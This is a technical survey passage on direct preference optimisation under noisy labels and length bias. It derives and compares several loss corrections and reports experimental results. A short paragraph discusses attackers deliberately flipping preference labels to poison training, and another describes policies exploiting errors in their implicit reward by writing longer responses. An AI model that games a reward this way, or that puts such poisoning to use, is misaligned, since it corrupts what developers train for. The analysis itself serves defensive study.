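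Random flips preserve the direction of a preference only on average, over many labels. If one response is preferred with probability $p = 0.9$, the majority of three labels favors it 97% of the time without flips, 83% with 20% flips, and 62% with 40% flips. When two responses are almost equally preferred, measuring their reward difference as precisely as without flips takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. For $p = 0.9$, a 20% flip rate requires 5.9 times as many labels.

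As with close pairs, a model with enough capacity can memorise individual labels instead of averaging over similar pairs. Memorising a flipped label reduces the training loss, because the loss on that pair stays high until the model gives the worse response the higher implicit reward.

Results by training epoch (one full pass over the data) fit this explanation. *ROPO* trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's chosen ones. With 20% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell between the first and third epochs, from 56.8% to 48.6% with Mistral and from 42.4% to 39.2% with Llama. Without added flips, the win rate with Llama rose from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second epochs.

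### Conservative DPO

The simplest correction is to assume that every label has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong and mix in that much of the reversed loss. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed this in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. Write $\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log\sigma(s)$ for the loss on the recorded label, where $s$ is now positive if the policy has moved in the label's direction. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the formula as

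$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(s) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-s)$$

This is the soft-label loss with $q = 1-\varepsilon$ for every pair. The update weight is $\sigma(-s) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $s = \text{logit}(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the margin on a single label stops growing at 2.20, and above that the update reduces it. This limits the damage a flipped label can do, however long training lasts.

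cDPO adds to the shrinkage caused by the flips, because mixing in the reversed loss has the same effect on average as flipping a further share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. If the true share is 0.9 and the real flip rate is 20%, the observed share is 0.74, and cDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ fits a share of 0.644. The best $s$ falls from 1.05 to 0.59. cDPO therefore protects against memorisation but weakens the preferences the model learns, which makes it a poor choice when the model has little opportunity to memorise.

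### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a loss that does remove the shrinkage on average. They call it robust DPO, or rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(s) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-s)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The rDPO formula differs from cDPO's in the minus sign and the division. Some later papers print the cDPO formula under the name rDPO, so the sign is worth checking before comparing results.

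To see that rDPO is unbiased, take one pair and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on its correct label and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss on the reversed one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is intact, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the two losses trade places. The expected value is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}'\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}' - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\mathcal{L}}{1-2\varepsilon} = \mathcal{L}$$

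The terms in $\mathcal{L}'$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$, so on average the loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones. With enough labels, the best margin in the example with an observed share of 0.74 returns to 2.20.

The correction has a drawback when labels are few. Since $\mathcal{L}(-s) = \mathcal{L}(s) + s$, the loss on one recorded label simplifies to

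$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \mathcal{L}(s) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,s$$

The first term approaches zero as $s$ grows, but the second falls without limit, so the loss has no lower bound. The update weight is $\sigma(-s) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it never drops below 0.33, even for a label the model has learned perfectly. The margin stays bounded if opposing labels on similar pairs cancel this constant push. If the model can fit each pair separately, nothing cancels it, and the margin on a memorised flipped pair keeps growing in the wrong direction.

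The loss also becomes noisier as margins grow. Chowdhury and colleagues derive its variance before the division by $1-2\varepsilon$. The two losses differ by the size of the margin $s$, so the variance after the division is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. At a flip rate of 40%, the standard deviation on one pair is about 2.4 times the size of its margin. The paper's proof that the variance stays bounded assumes that the policy's scores, and therefore the margins, are bounded.

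They also prove a limit on how far the trained policy's reward can fall below the best policy's. rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to achieve the same guarantee as DPO on clean data, the same factor as for measuring a nearly even preference. The proof covers log-linear policies, a simple class in which only the final layer's weights can change, and requires reference responses that cover the relevant features well.

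The guarantee also requires the right value of $\varepsilon$. In general, rDPO fits a share of

$$\tilde p + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}(2\tilde p - 1)$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ too low is much safer than setting it too high. If the real flip rate is 20% and the developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fitted share in the example is 0.80 instead of 0.90, which is still better than 0.74. If no labels are flipped and the developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formula gives 1.17. No probability can exceed 1, so $s$ has no finite best value. The same happens for every pair whose observed share is above $1-\varepsilon$.

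### Dr. DPO and ROPO

cDPO and rDPO treat every pair alike. Dr. DPO and ROPO, both from 2024, instead reduce the influence of pairs whose labels the policy contradicts.

Wu and colleagues changed how DPO averages over the dataset. Dr. DPO minimises

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

where $\beta'$ is a new constant, with 1 as the default. Compared with DPO, it multiplies a pair's gradient by $\sigma(s)^{1/\beta'}$ divided by the dataset's average of that quantity. In their toy example with $\beta' = 0.1$, one pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. The multipliers come out at about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair has almost no influence.

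The Dr. DPO paper derives its method from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally prepares a model for the worst case by giving more weight to the examples it handles badly. Dr. DPO instead gives more weight to the examples the model handles well, because its objective chooses the weights that make the labels most likely, although the paper describes this as optimising for the worst case. This weighting is sensible if hard examples are mostly flips.

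ROPO adds a second term to the DPO loss:

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(s) + \alpha\,\sigma(-s)\Big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 14 in the main experiments. The added term never exceeds $\alpha$, but the ordinary loss grows without limit as $s$ becomes more negative. For the added term alone, *ROPO* proves that random flips below 50% don't change the best policy. The table compares the update weights for a recorded label. It uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for cDPO and rDPO, and $\beta' = 1$ with an assumed average $\sigma(s)$ of 0.5 for Dr. DPO.

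| Loss | $s=-6$ | $s=-2$ | $s=0$ | $s=2$ | $s=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| cDPO | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| ROPO | 0.26 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

A flipped pair usually drifts to the left of this table as the model learns from the other pairs. ROPO and Dr. DPO then give it less weight, and DPO gives it more. A correctly labeled pair that is hard to learn drifts the same way, so a model trained with ROPO or Dr. DPO may never learn it. These two methods also can't distinguish flipped pairs from correct ones at the first step, when every pair has $s = 0$.

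Making a loss resistant to flipped labels also discards information about how strong a preference is. ROPO's added term is smallest when the model assigns the majority's choice a probability of 1, so on its own the term gives a 55% preference and a 95% preference the same best policy. With $\alpha = 14$, the combined loss raises the best $s$ for a 55% preference from 0.20 to 1.30. Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ also has the same best policy for both preferences, because minimising $-\log \mathbb{E}[\sigma(s)]$ over the dataset is equivalent to minimising the average of $\sigma(-s)$, which is ROPO's added term.

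The full ROPO method also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest losses after a round of training. For the prompt in each dropped pair, the model writes three new responses. The method pairs each of the two original responses with each new one, treating the original as chosen and the new one as rejected. It adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss to the dataset before training resumes. In a test with Llama 2 7B on the Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with 34% of those with the highest DPO losses, so the ROPO filter still selected many pairs whose labels the researchers hadn't flipped.

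### Tests with random flips

Several papers tested these methods by reversing 40% of the labels at random. In the table, the film-review score comes from a sentiment classifier, and the win rates come from GPT-4.

| Source | Model and data | Score | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2 large, film reviews | Mean reward | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | – |
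| Wu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF | Reward accuracy | 55.2% | 55.3% | 57.1% | Dr. DPO: 58.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF | Win rate | 49.0% | 45.7% | 53.5% | Dr. DPO: 61.7% |
| *ROPO* | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 82.7% | 58.9% | 83.2% | ROPO: 87.7% |
| *ROPO* | Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 54.0% | 54.2% | 55.9% | ROPO: 66.7% |
| *ROPO* | Mistral 7B, Reddit summaries | Win rate | 49.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% | ROPO: 75.8% |

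rDPO beats DPO and cDPO in every row, although often by little. cDPO rarely helps. One of its scores, the 58.9% for Mistral 7B, needs caution. The appendix to *ROPO* prints the cDPO formula with its two weights swapped, which would train the model towards the rejected response. This may be only a misprint.

The film-review test is unusually favourable to rDPO. All preferences favour positive reviews, and the reward can't exceed 1, so a model that overshoots loses no reward. Training also went through the 10,000 pairs only about 1.6 times, so the model had little opportunity to memorise them.

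Results conflict on whether rDPO outperforms DPO when no flips are added to the data. In *ROPO*, rDPO scored below DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO did better than DPO with Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, using $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Relative to the starting model, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

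ROPO's scores reflect more than its resistance to flips. On Reddit summaries without added flips, Mistral 7B's win rate was 79.0% with ROPO and 63.0% with DPO. The researchers attribute such gains to noise already in the data, but ROPO also trains on newly written responses, which could help even if every label were correct. They tested ROPO's parts separately on UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B. With 40% flips, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and adding new responses lowered it to 87.7%. The researchers call the filter the most effective part, but in this test the new loss raised the win rate about twice as much. Without added flips, the new loss alone scored 1.4 points lower than DPO.

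Win rates also vary for reasons other than label noise. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no added flips to 61.7% with 40% of labels flipped. Flipping labels is unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of a few points between methods may mean very little.

### How accuracy falls as flips increase

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, DPO's reward accuracy on HH-RLHF was 63.6% without added flips, 62.3% at a 10% flip rate, 61.3% at 20%, 58.5% at 30% and 55.2% at 40%. Accuracy fell by about 2 points as the flip rate rose from 0 to 20%, then by about 6 more as it rose to 40%. Gao, Alon and Metzler found a similar pattern in win rates.

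Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer a theory of this pattern. They analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it does in practice, whereas older analyses of generalisation usually assume that it continues until the loss is nearly zero. They track how flipped labels move the boundary between the two kinds of example that the model has to separate. Their results cover DPO and related losses.

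They represent each prompt by the model's internal activations, which they treat as points on a sphere with $d$ dimensions. The points form two clusters. In one, the correct response is a particular token, and in the other it is a different token. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster concentrates around its centre. With $N$ training pairs and sufficiently distinct clusters, they prove that the share of new pairs with the wrong sign of $s$ is, with high probability, at most

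$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{if}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the first expression. It matters only through the condition, so clear data can tolerate flip rates close to 50% if there are enough pairs. Going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 shrinks the required distance from 50% by a factor of about eight. Loose clusters make that distance larger, and errors start to increase at lower flip rates.

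The theory also covers labels that are random because the responses are close in quality. Im and Li convert this uncertainty into an equivalent flip rate and obtain almost the same results. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that different kinds of random noise did similar harm when the noise rate was the same.

The theory assumes much simpler data than real preference data, with single-token responses. It also measures only the sign of $s$, so a model could satisfy the bound even if its preferences became much too weak or the quality of its text declined.

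### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when the responses are long or hard to understand. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$. Their method, FA-DPO (short for Flipping-Aware DPO), maximises the probability of the recorded label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(s) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-s)\big]$$

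Xu and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss recovers the true preference probability, provided that the flip rates are correct. For example, with an observed share of 0.74 and $\varepsilon_i = 0.2$, the minimum lies where $0.8\,\sigma(s) + 0.2\,\sigma(-s) = 0.74$, which gives $\sigma(s) = 0.9$. Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the loss with a single $\varepsilon$ and rejected it as biased, because its average on noisy labels differs from the clean DPO loss, even though both have their minimum in the same place.

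The update weight is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(s)}{\varepsilon_i + (1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(s)}\;\sigma(-s)$$

For a flip rate of 0.2, the weight is 0.30 at $s = 0$ and only 0.007 at $s = -6$. A label that is very unlikely under the model has little influence because it is more likely to have been flipped than to be correct. The weight is zero when $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$ and negative above 0.5, so the update then makes the reversed label more likely.

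Xu and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon_i$ with logistic regression on six features of the pair: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards. None of these features depends on which response is labeled as chosen. They train this flip model first, then alternate between it and the language model.

The proof that the flip model converges assumes that the language model's preferences are already accurate, but the language model needs accurate flip rates to learn those preferences. If 74% of labels favor one response, the true share could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, or 74% with none flipped. The method can distinguish these cases only by assuming that flips depend on the six features in a simple way.

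FA-DPO did well in tests with added flips. For Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, its reward accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 65.0% for DPO, 65.7% for cDPO, 64.0% for rDPO and 66.6% for ROPO. But the researchers chose which pairs to flip using a logistic model built on the same kinds of feature that FA-DPO uses, flipping every pair whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8, so the noise had nearly the form that FA-DPO is designed to correct. As a partial precaution, they let FA-DPO use only the length features in these tests.

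These experiments show that the harm from flips depends heavily on which pairs are flipped. Pythia 1B, trained with DPO on a version of Anthropic's data called HH_Golden, beat its starting model in 87.0% of comparisons without added flips, but in only 34.1% with 10% flips. Its reward accuracy fell much less, from 98.9% to 93.5%. Random flips at that rate did far less harm in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The models and datasets differ, but a likely reason is that flips concentrated on pairs with similar features don't average out, because most of the labels among those pairs are wrong even though the overall flip rate is low.

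The win rates are erratic here too. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.4% as the share of added flips rose to 20%, then rose to 64.7% at 30%. Without added flips, FA-DPO had higher reward accuracy than DPO on UltraFeedback (73.1% against 68.2%), but its win rate was no better.

### Errors in soft labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address a different error. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that A beats B and supposes that the estimate may be somewhat wrong. For each pair, it trains against the least favourable probability $p$ that satisfies

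$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$$

where $\rho$ sets the allowed error. If the model currently favours A, the least favourable value is $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or 0 if that is negative. If the model favours B, the sign before the root is plus and the upper limit is 1. The formula adds almost no computing cost.

DPO-PRO softens strong preferences and ignores weak ones. With $\rho = 0.04$ and $q = 0.8$, it fits 0.72 instead of 0.8, which lowers the best $s$ from 1.39 to 0.94. With the same $\rho$ and $q = 0.55$, the allowed range extends below one half, so the best $s$ is exactly 0.

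DPO-PRO doesn't protect against flips in ordinary preference data. A single binary label gives $q = 1$, where the allowed error is zero, so DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest using $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1 for such labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.04$, the best $s$ is then 1.66, the same as for cDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.16$.

In reported tests, DPO-PRO coped better than DPO with noisy preferences on UltraFeedback and on a public health task. In the UltraFeedback test, a reward model supplied the true probabilities, and the noise moved each one towards one half, following the formula for random flips. So every pair had a soft label that was too close to one half but still favoured the right response. This differs from a dataset in which some labels are correct and others are completely reversed.

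### How realistic are random flips?

Random flips are a reasonable model of misclicks and of a script that scrambles labels regardless of their content, but less so of errors that are more common on close pairs. For the film-review test, Chowdhury and colleagues removed close pairs before adding flips, so every flip reversed a fairly clear preference.

Systematic errors fit the model even less well. If an AI judge regularly mistakes confident prose for accuracy, the corrections that assume a single flip rate cannot remove the resulting bias.

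Added flips also come on top of errors already in the dataset, so the "0%" column in these studies is not a test on clean data. If 10% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips a random 20%, the share of wrong labels becomes $0.1 + 0.2 - 2(0.1)(0.2) = 26\%$. Wu and colleagues suggest that Dr. DPO's gains without added flips are evidence of existing errors, and point out that rDPO also worked best on HH-RLHF with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But this setting isn't an estimate of the dataset's flip rate, because it also raises the update weight at the first step from 0.50 to 0.625, and part of the benefit may come from larger steps.

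rDPO can also erase a real minority preference. If a developer applies it with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ to the original egg example, where tastes differ and no labels are flipped, the fitted share rises from 58% to 90%, and the model learns the majority's taste at full strength.

Deliberate flipping can do more damage than random errors at the same rate, because an attacker can pick the pairs that most influence the model. Since one flip changes a pair's gradient by $\nabla_\theta s$, reversing $k$ of $n$ labels can change the average gradient by at most $k/n$ times the largest norm of $\nabla_\theta s$ in the dataset. Trimming the pairs with the largest norms lowers this limit, but it also discards correct labels that the model could have learned the most from.

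## Length bias

Length bias pushes in the same direction across the whole dataset and can reverse a preference, whereas random flips at a rate below one half only weaken it. One source of the bias is judges who favour longer responses when they label pairs. The other is DPO's loss, which sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the same change per token moves the implicit margin further for a long response than for a short one.

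### Length in the labels

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning theory, attributes length bias to reward models as well as human raters. A simple way to represent the bias is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\text{logit}\,P(A \succ B) = q + \lambda\,(|A| - |B|)$$

Here $q$ is the true reward difference in A's favour, $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the bias. Suppose $\lambda = 0.005$ and A is 100 tokens longer than B, but its true reward is 0.3 lower. The logit is then $-0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2$, so A wins 55% of the time, compared with 43% if length had no effect. The implicit margin that minimizes DPO's expected loss is 0.2 in favour of the worse response, when it should be 0.3 in favour of the better one, and collecting more labels with the same bias does not correct this.

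A small average difference in length can reflect a strong bias if the two responses in a pair seldom differ much in length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) reports that chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. When the bias is weak, the chosen response is longer on average by about $\lambda/2$ times the variance of the length difference. Using the spread of lengths in the paper, this gives a $\lambda$ of very roughly 0.0007 for HH-RLHF and 0.014 for the summaries. These estimates are good only to an order of magnitude, because they assume that the two lengths vary independently and that extra length has no real value.

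### Why corrections for random flips miss it

Length bias always helps the longer response, whereas a random flip is equally likely to hurt either one. In the example above, length bias moves the share preferring A from 43% to 55%. This bias can't be detected from the labels alone, because a small true preference for A would also produce 55%.

Corrections for random flips can make this error worse. Robust DPO (rDPO) with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ treats the 55% preference for the worse response as a stronger preference weakened by random flips, and raises the optimal margin in favour of that response from 0.20 to 0.34. Conservative DPO lowers the margin to 0.12, which still favours the worse response. Once the policy has learned to favour long responses, ROPO and Dr. DPO also discount labels from raters who resisted the bias and chose the shorter response.

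Methods that look for disagreement between annotators also miss a length bias that they all share, because a shared bias creates no disagreement. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested one such method, Group-DRO, on MultiPref, the dataset with four human votes per pair. Group-DRO trains for the group of annotators that the model serves worst. It changed neither the length of the responses nor the policy's preference for longer ones. Tests that inject noise by flipping random pairs rarely reveal the problem either, although the tests of a method called GAPO include flips that depend on length.

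### Length in the loss

The implicit margin $s$ is a difference between two sums over tokens. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by the same amount $\delta$, relative to the reference model. The margin then changes by

$$\Delta s = \beta\,\delta\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer, the margin is 0.5. By DPO's measure, the policy now has a 62% preference for the chosen response, although it has learned nothing about which response is better. If the chosen response were 100 tokens shorter, the same shift would give a margin of −0.5.

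This calculation connects the two sources of bias, because if the labels contain a length term of $\lambda$ per token, a uniform shift of $\delta = \lambda/\beta$ fits it exactly. For $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the shift is 0.05, as in the example. The probability ratio between a response and one 100 tokens shorter is then about 150 times higher under the policy than under the reference model. Halving $\beta$ doubles the shift, which agrees with the finding by Park and colleagues that smaller values of $\beta$ lead to longer responses. They attribute this more generally to the policy having more freedom to move away from the reference model.

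The labels also determine the initial direction of the uniform shift. At the start of training, every pair has an update weight of one half, so the average pull on $\delta$ is $\beta/2$ times the average length difference between chosen and rejected responses. This pull would be zero if the two average lengths were equal. In this simple picture, the sum over tokens makes it easy for the model to fit a length difference already in the data, but doesn't create a preference for length by itself.

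In real training, tokens don't all shift by the same amount, and the update pushes the two responses in opposite directions, so a uniform shift is at most one component of the change. The model also can't raise the probability of every possible text, because probabilities must sum to one. The shift $\delta$ can be negative, because DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, a uniform shift of −0.05 would reduce the pair's margin by 0.5 and raise its update weight from 0.50 to 0.62.

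Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, give a somewhat different account. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter, and that the overestimated pairs contribute more to the gradient. But an inflated margin lowers a pair's weight in the update, so any larger contribution must come from summing the gradient over more tokens.

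The experiment with SamPO, a modified DPO loss, is still good evidence that the loss matters. The researchers trained Tülu 2 13B separately on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one where the chosen response was longer and one where it was shorter. The starting model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. DPO on the long set raised this to 51.0, but DPO on the short set lowered it to 40.6, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO on the short set averaged 49.7. Both losses used the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain the drop under DPO.

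The uniform shift may explain this. When every chosen response is shorter, a policy can satisfy all the labels by making ordinary text less likely, because the longer rejected response then loses more log-probability. With $\delta = -0.05$ and a difference of 100 tokens, each pair's margin grows by 0.5 while the model gets worse at writing. Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

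### When longer responses are better

Some of the preference for length is justified. For example, a recipe that includes the cooking time is longer and more useful than one that leaves it out. *BA-DPO* makes this point about its own results on MultiPref, where length has no natural target, so token counts show how much a policy's response length has changed but not whether the new length is right.

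This makes $\lambda$ difficult to estimate. Suppose that raters have a bias of 0.005 per token, and that each extra token also adds 0.002 of true reward on average. An estimate based only on labels and lengths would then be 0.007 per token. If a developer subtracts all of it, a response that is 100 tokens longer and truly better by 0.1 ends up with a margin of −0.1, so the correction reverses a correct preference.

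*BA-DPO* reports two different estimates of length bias. The first, made before training, counted every win of the longer response as bias and came out at 0.99. The method's own estimate, learned during training, settled between 0.77 and 0.81 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and between 0.69 and 0.71 for one with 8 billion. Neither estimate has been verified against the true bias, because nobody knows how much quality the longer responses added.

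Evaluation has the same problem. A win rate can rise because a model writes better answers or because it writes longer ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, separate the two with a regression. They model the judge's verdict on a response from model $m$ against one from the baseline $b$ as

$$\text{logit}\,P = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\text{sd}(\Delta L)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

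The first term is the overall difference between the models, the second is the effect of the length difference $\Delta L$, and the third allows for the difficulty of the instruction $x$. The tanh function levels off, so additional length matters less and less. Setting the second term to zero in the fitted regression and recomputing the win rate estimates how often the model would win if both responses had the same length. In the example with a 55% win rate, removing the length term would give 43%.

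To test the correction, they asked models for either concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

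Controlling for length doesn't fully separate length bias from quality. An older version of GPT-4 still had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% with concise answers and 33.8% with detailed ones. The correction may have been incomplete, or the detailed answers may have been better. The regression estimates the length effect for each model separately, so a consistent advantage in quality should be credited to the model rather than to length. But if a model writes more on the questions it knows most about, part of its knowledge will look like length bias. The people voting on Chatbot Arena may also favour length, so agreement with their votes doesn't prove that the correction is fair.

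A simpler approach is to compare models whose responses have the same average length. Park and colleagues did this by choosing training settings accordingly. This avoids the regression but can't match the lengths of individual answers.

### Penalising length

Park and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and subtract a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalised reward gives a loss usually called R-DPO:

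$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(s + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The plus sign looks wrong for a penalty, but it has the intended effect. When the chosen response is longer, the extra term already explains part of the label, so $s$ has less left to explain. If the labels contain a length term of $\lambda$ per token, the best margin for A over B is

$$s = q + (\lambda - \alpha)\,(|A| - |B|)$$

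If $\alpha = \lambda$, the penalty cancels the length bias and leaves only the quality difference. If $\alpha > \lambda$, the policy learns to prefer short responses. The penalty also makes the update weights unequal from the first step. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 if its chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

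The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. Plain DPO produced responses about twice as long as those in the datasets. With the penalty, responses were only slightly longer than the starting model's. At equal average length, the penalised models had win rates close to 20% higher than plain DPO on HH-RLHF and close to 15% higher on the summaries. However, plain DPO needed a $\beta$ of 0.5 to keep its responses that short, which also limited what else it could learn. When both methods used the same $\beta$, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, according to a GPT-4 judge that favours longer responses.

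Their penalties, 0.01 for HH-RLHF and 0.05 for the summaries, were much larger than the rough estimates of $\lambda$ above, but the responses still grew a little longer. If the estimates are even roughly correct, the length term in the labels can't be the only cause of this growth.

Park and colleagues examined another possible cause, the implicit reward that DPO assigns to single responses, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This reward had little or no relation to length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the trained policies' own responses. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward on unfamiliar text. But the reward would be somewhat related to length even without such errors. A policy's own samples consist of tokens to which it assigns, on average, a higher probability than the reference model does, so the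 log-ratio tends to grow with every token. Some of the 30 to 46% is therefore not evidence of a learned preference for length.

They also report a more persuasive result from training on HH-RLHF. Plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its responses were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. Its responses then kept getting longer, but its win rate didn't improve. The penalised model improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and responses about half as long.

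### Counting equal numbers of tokens

SamPO removes the length difference from the loss itself. It takes the length of the shorter response, $T_m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$, and draws that many tokens at random from the longer one:

$$s_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

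The sets $S_w$ and $S_l$ each contain $T_m$ token positions. For responses of 200 and 100 tokens, a uniform shift of 0.05 nats per token adds 5 nats to each side, so it cancels. The model still processes both responses in full, so every token keeps its context.

This solves only the problem in the loss. If 55% of the labels favour a padded response, the best value of $s_{\text{SamPO}}$ is still 0.20 in favour of that response. The policy can no longer reach that value with a uniform shift, but it can learn to give more probability to other features of long responses, such as extra caveats or a closing summary.

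### Averaging over tokens

Dividing each response's log-ratio by its length has a similar effect, without random sampling. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) gives the formula for this variant, LN-DPO:

$$s_{\text{LN}} = \frac{\beta'}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta'}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

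An average is much smaller than a sum, so $\beta'$ has to be larger than $\beta$. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses $\beta' = 5$. This is equivalent to ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ when both responses have 50 tokens, and with $\beta = 0.01$ when both have 500, so normalisation also changes how far the policy can move on long responses. *Limite 1B* divides by length to remove the part of the margin that reflects length rather than quality. Like SamPO, this addresses length bias in the loss, not in the labels.

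SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

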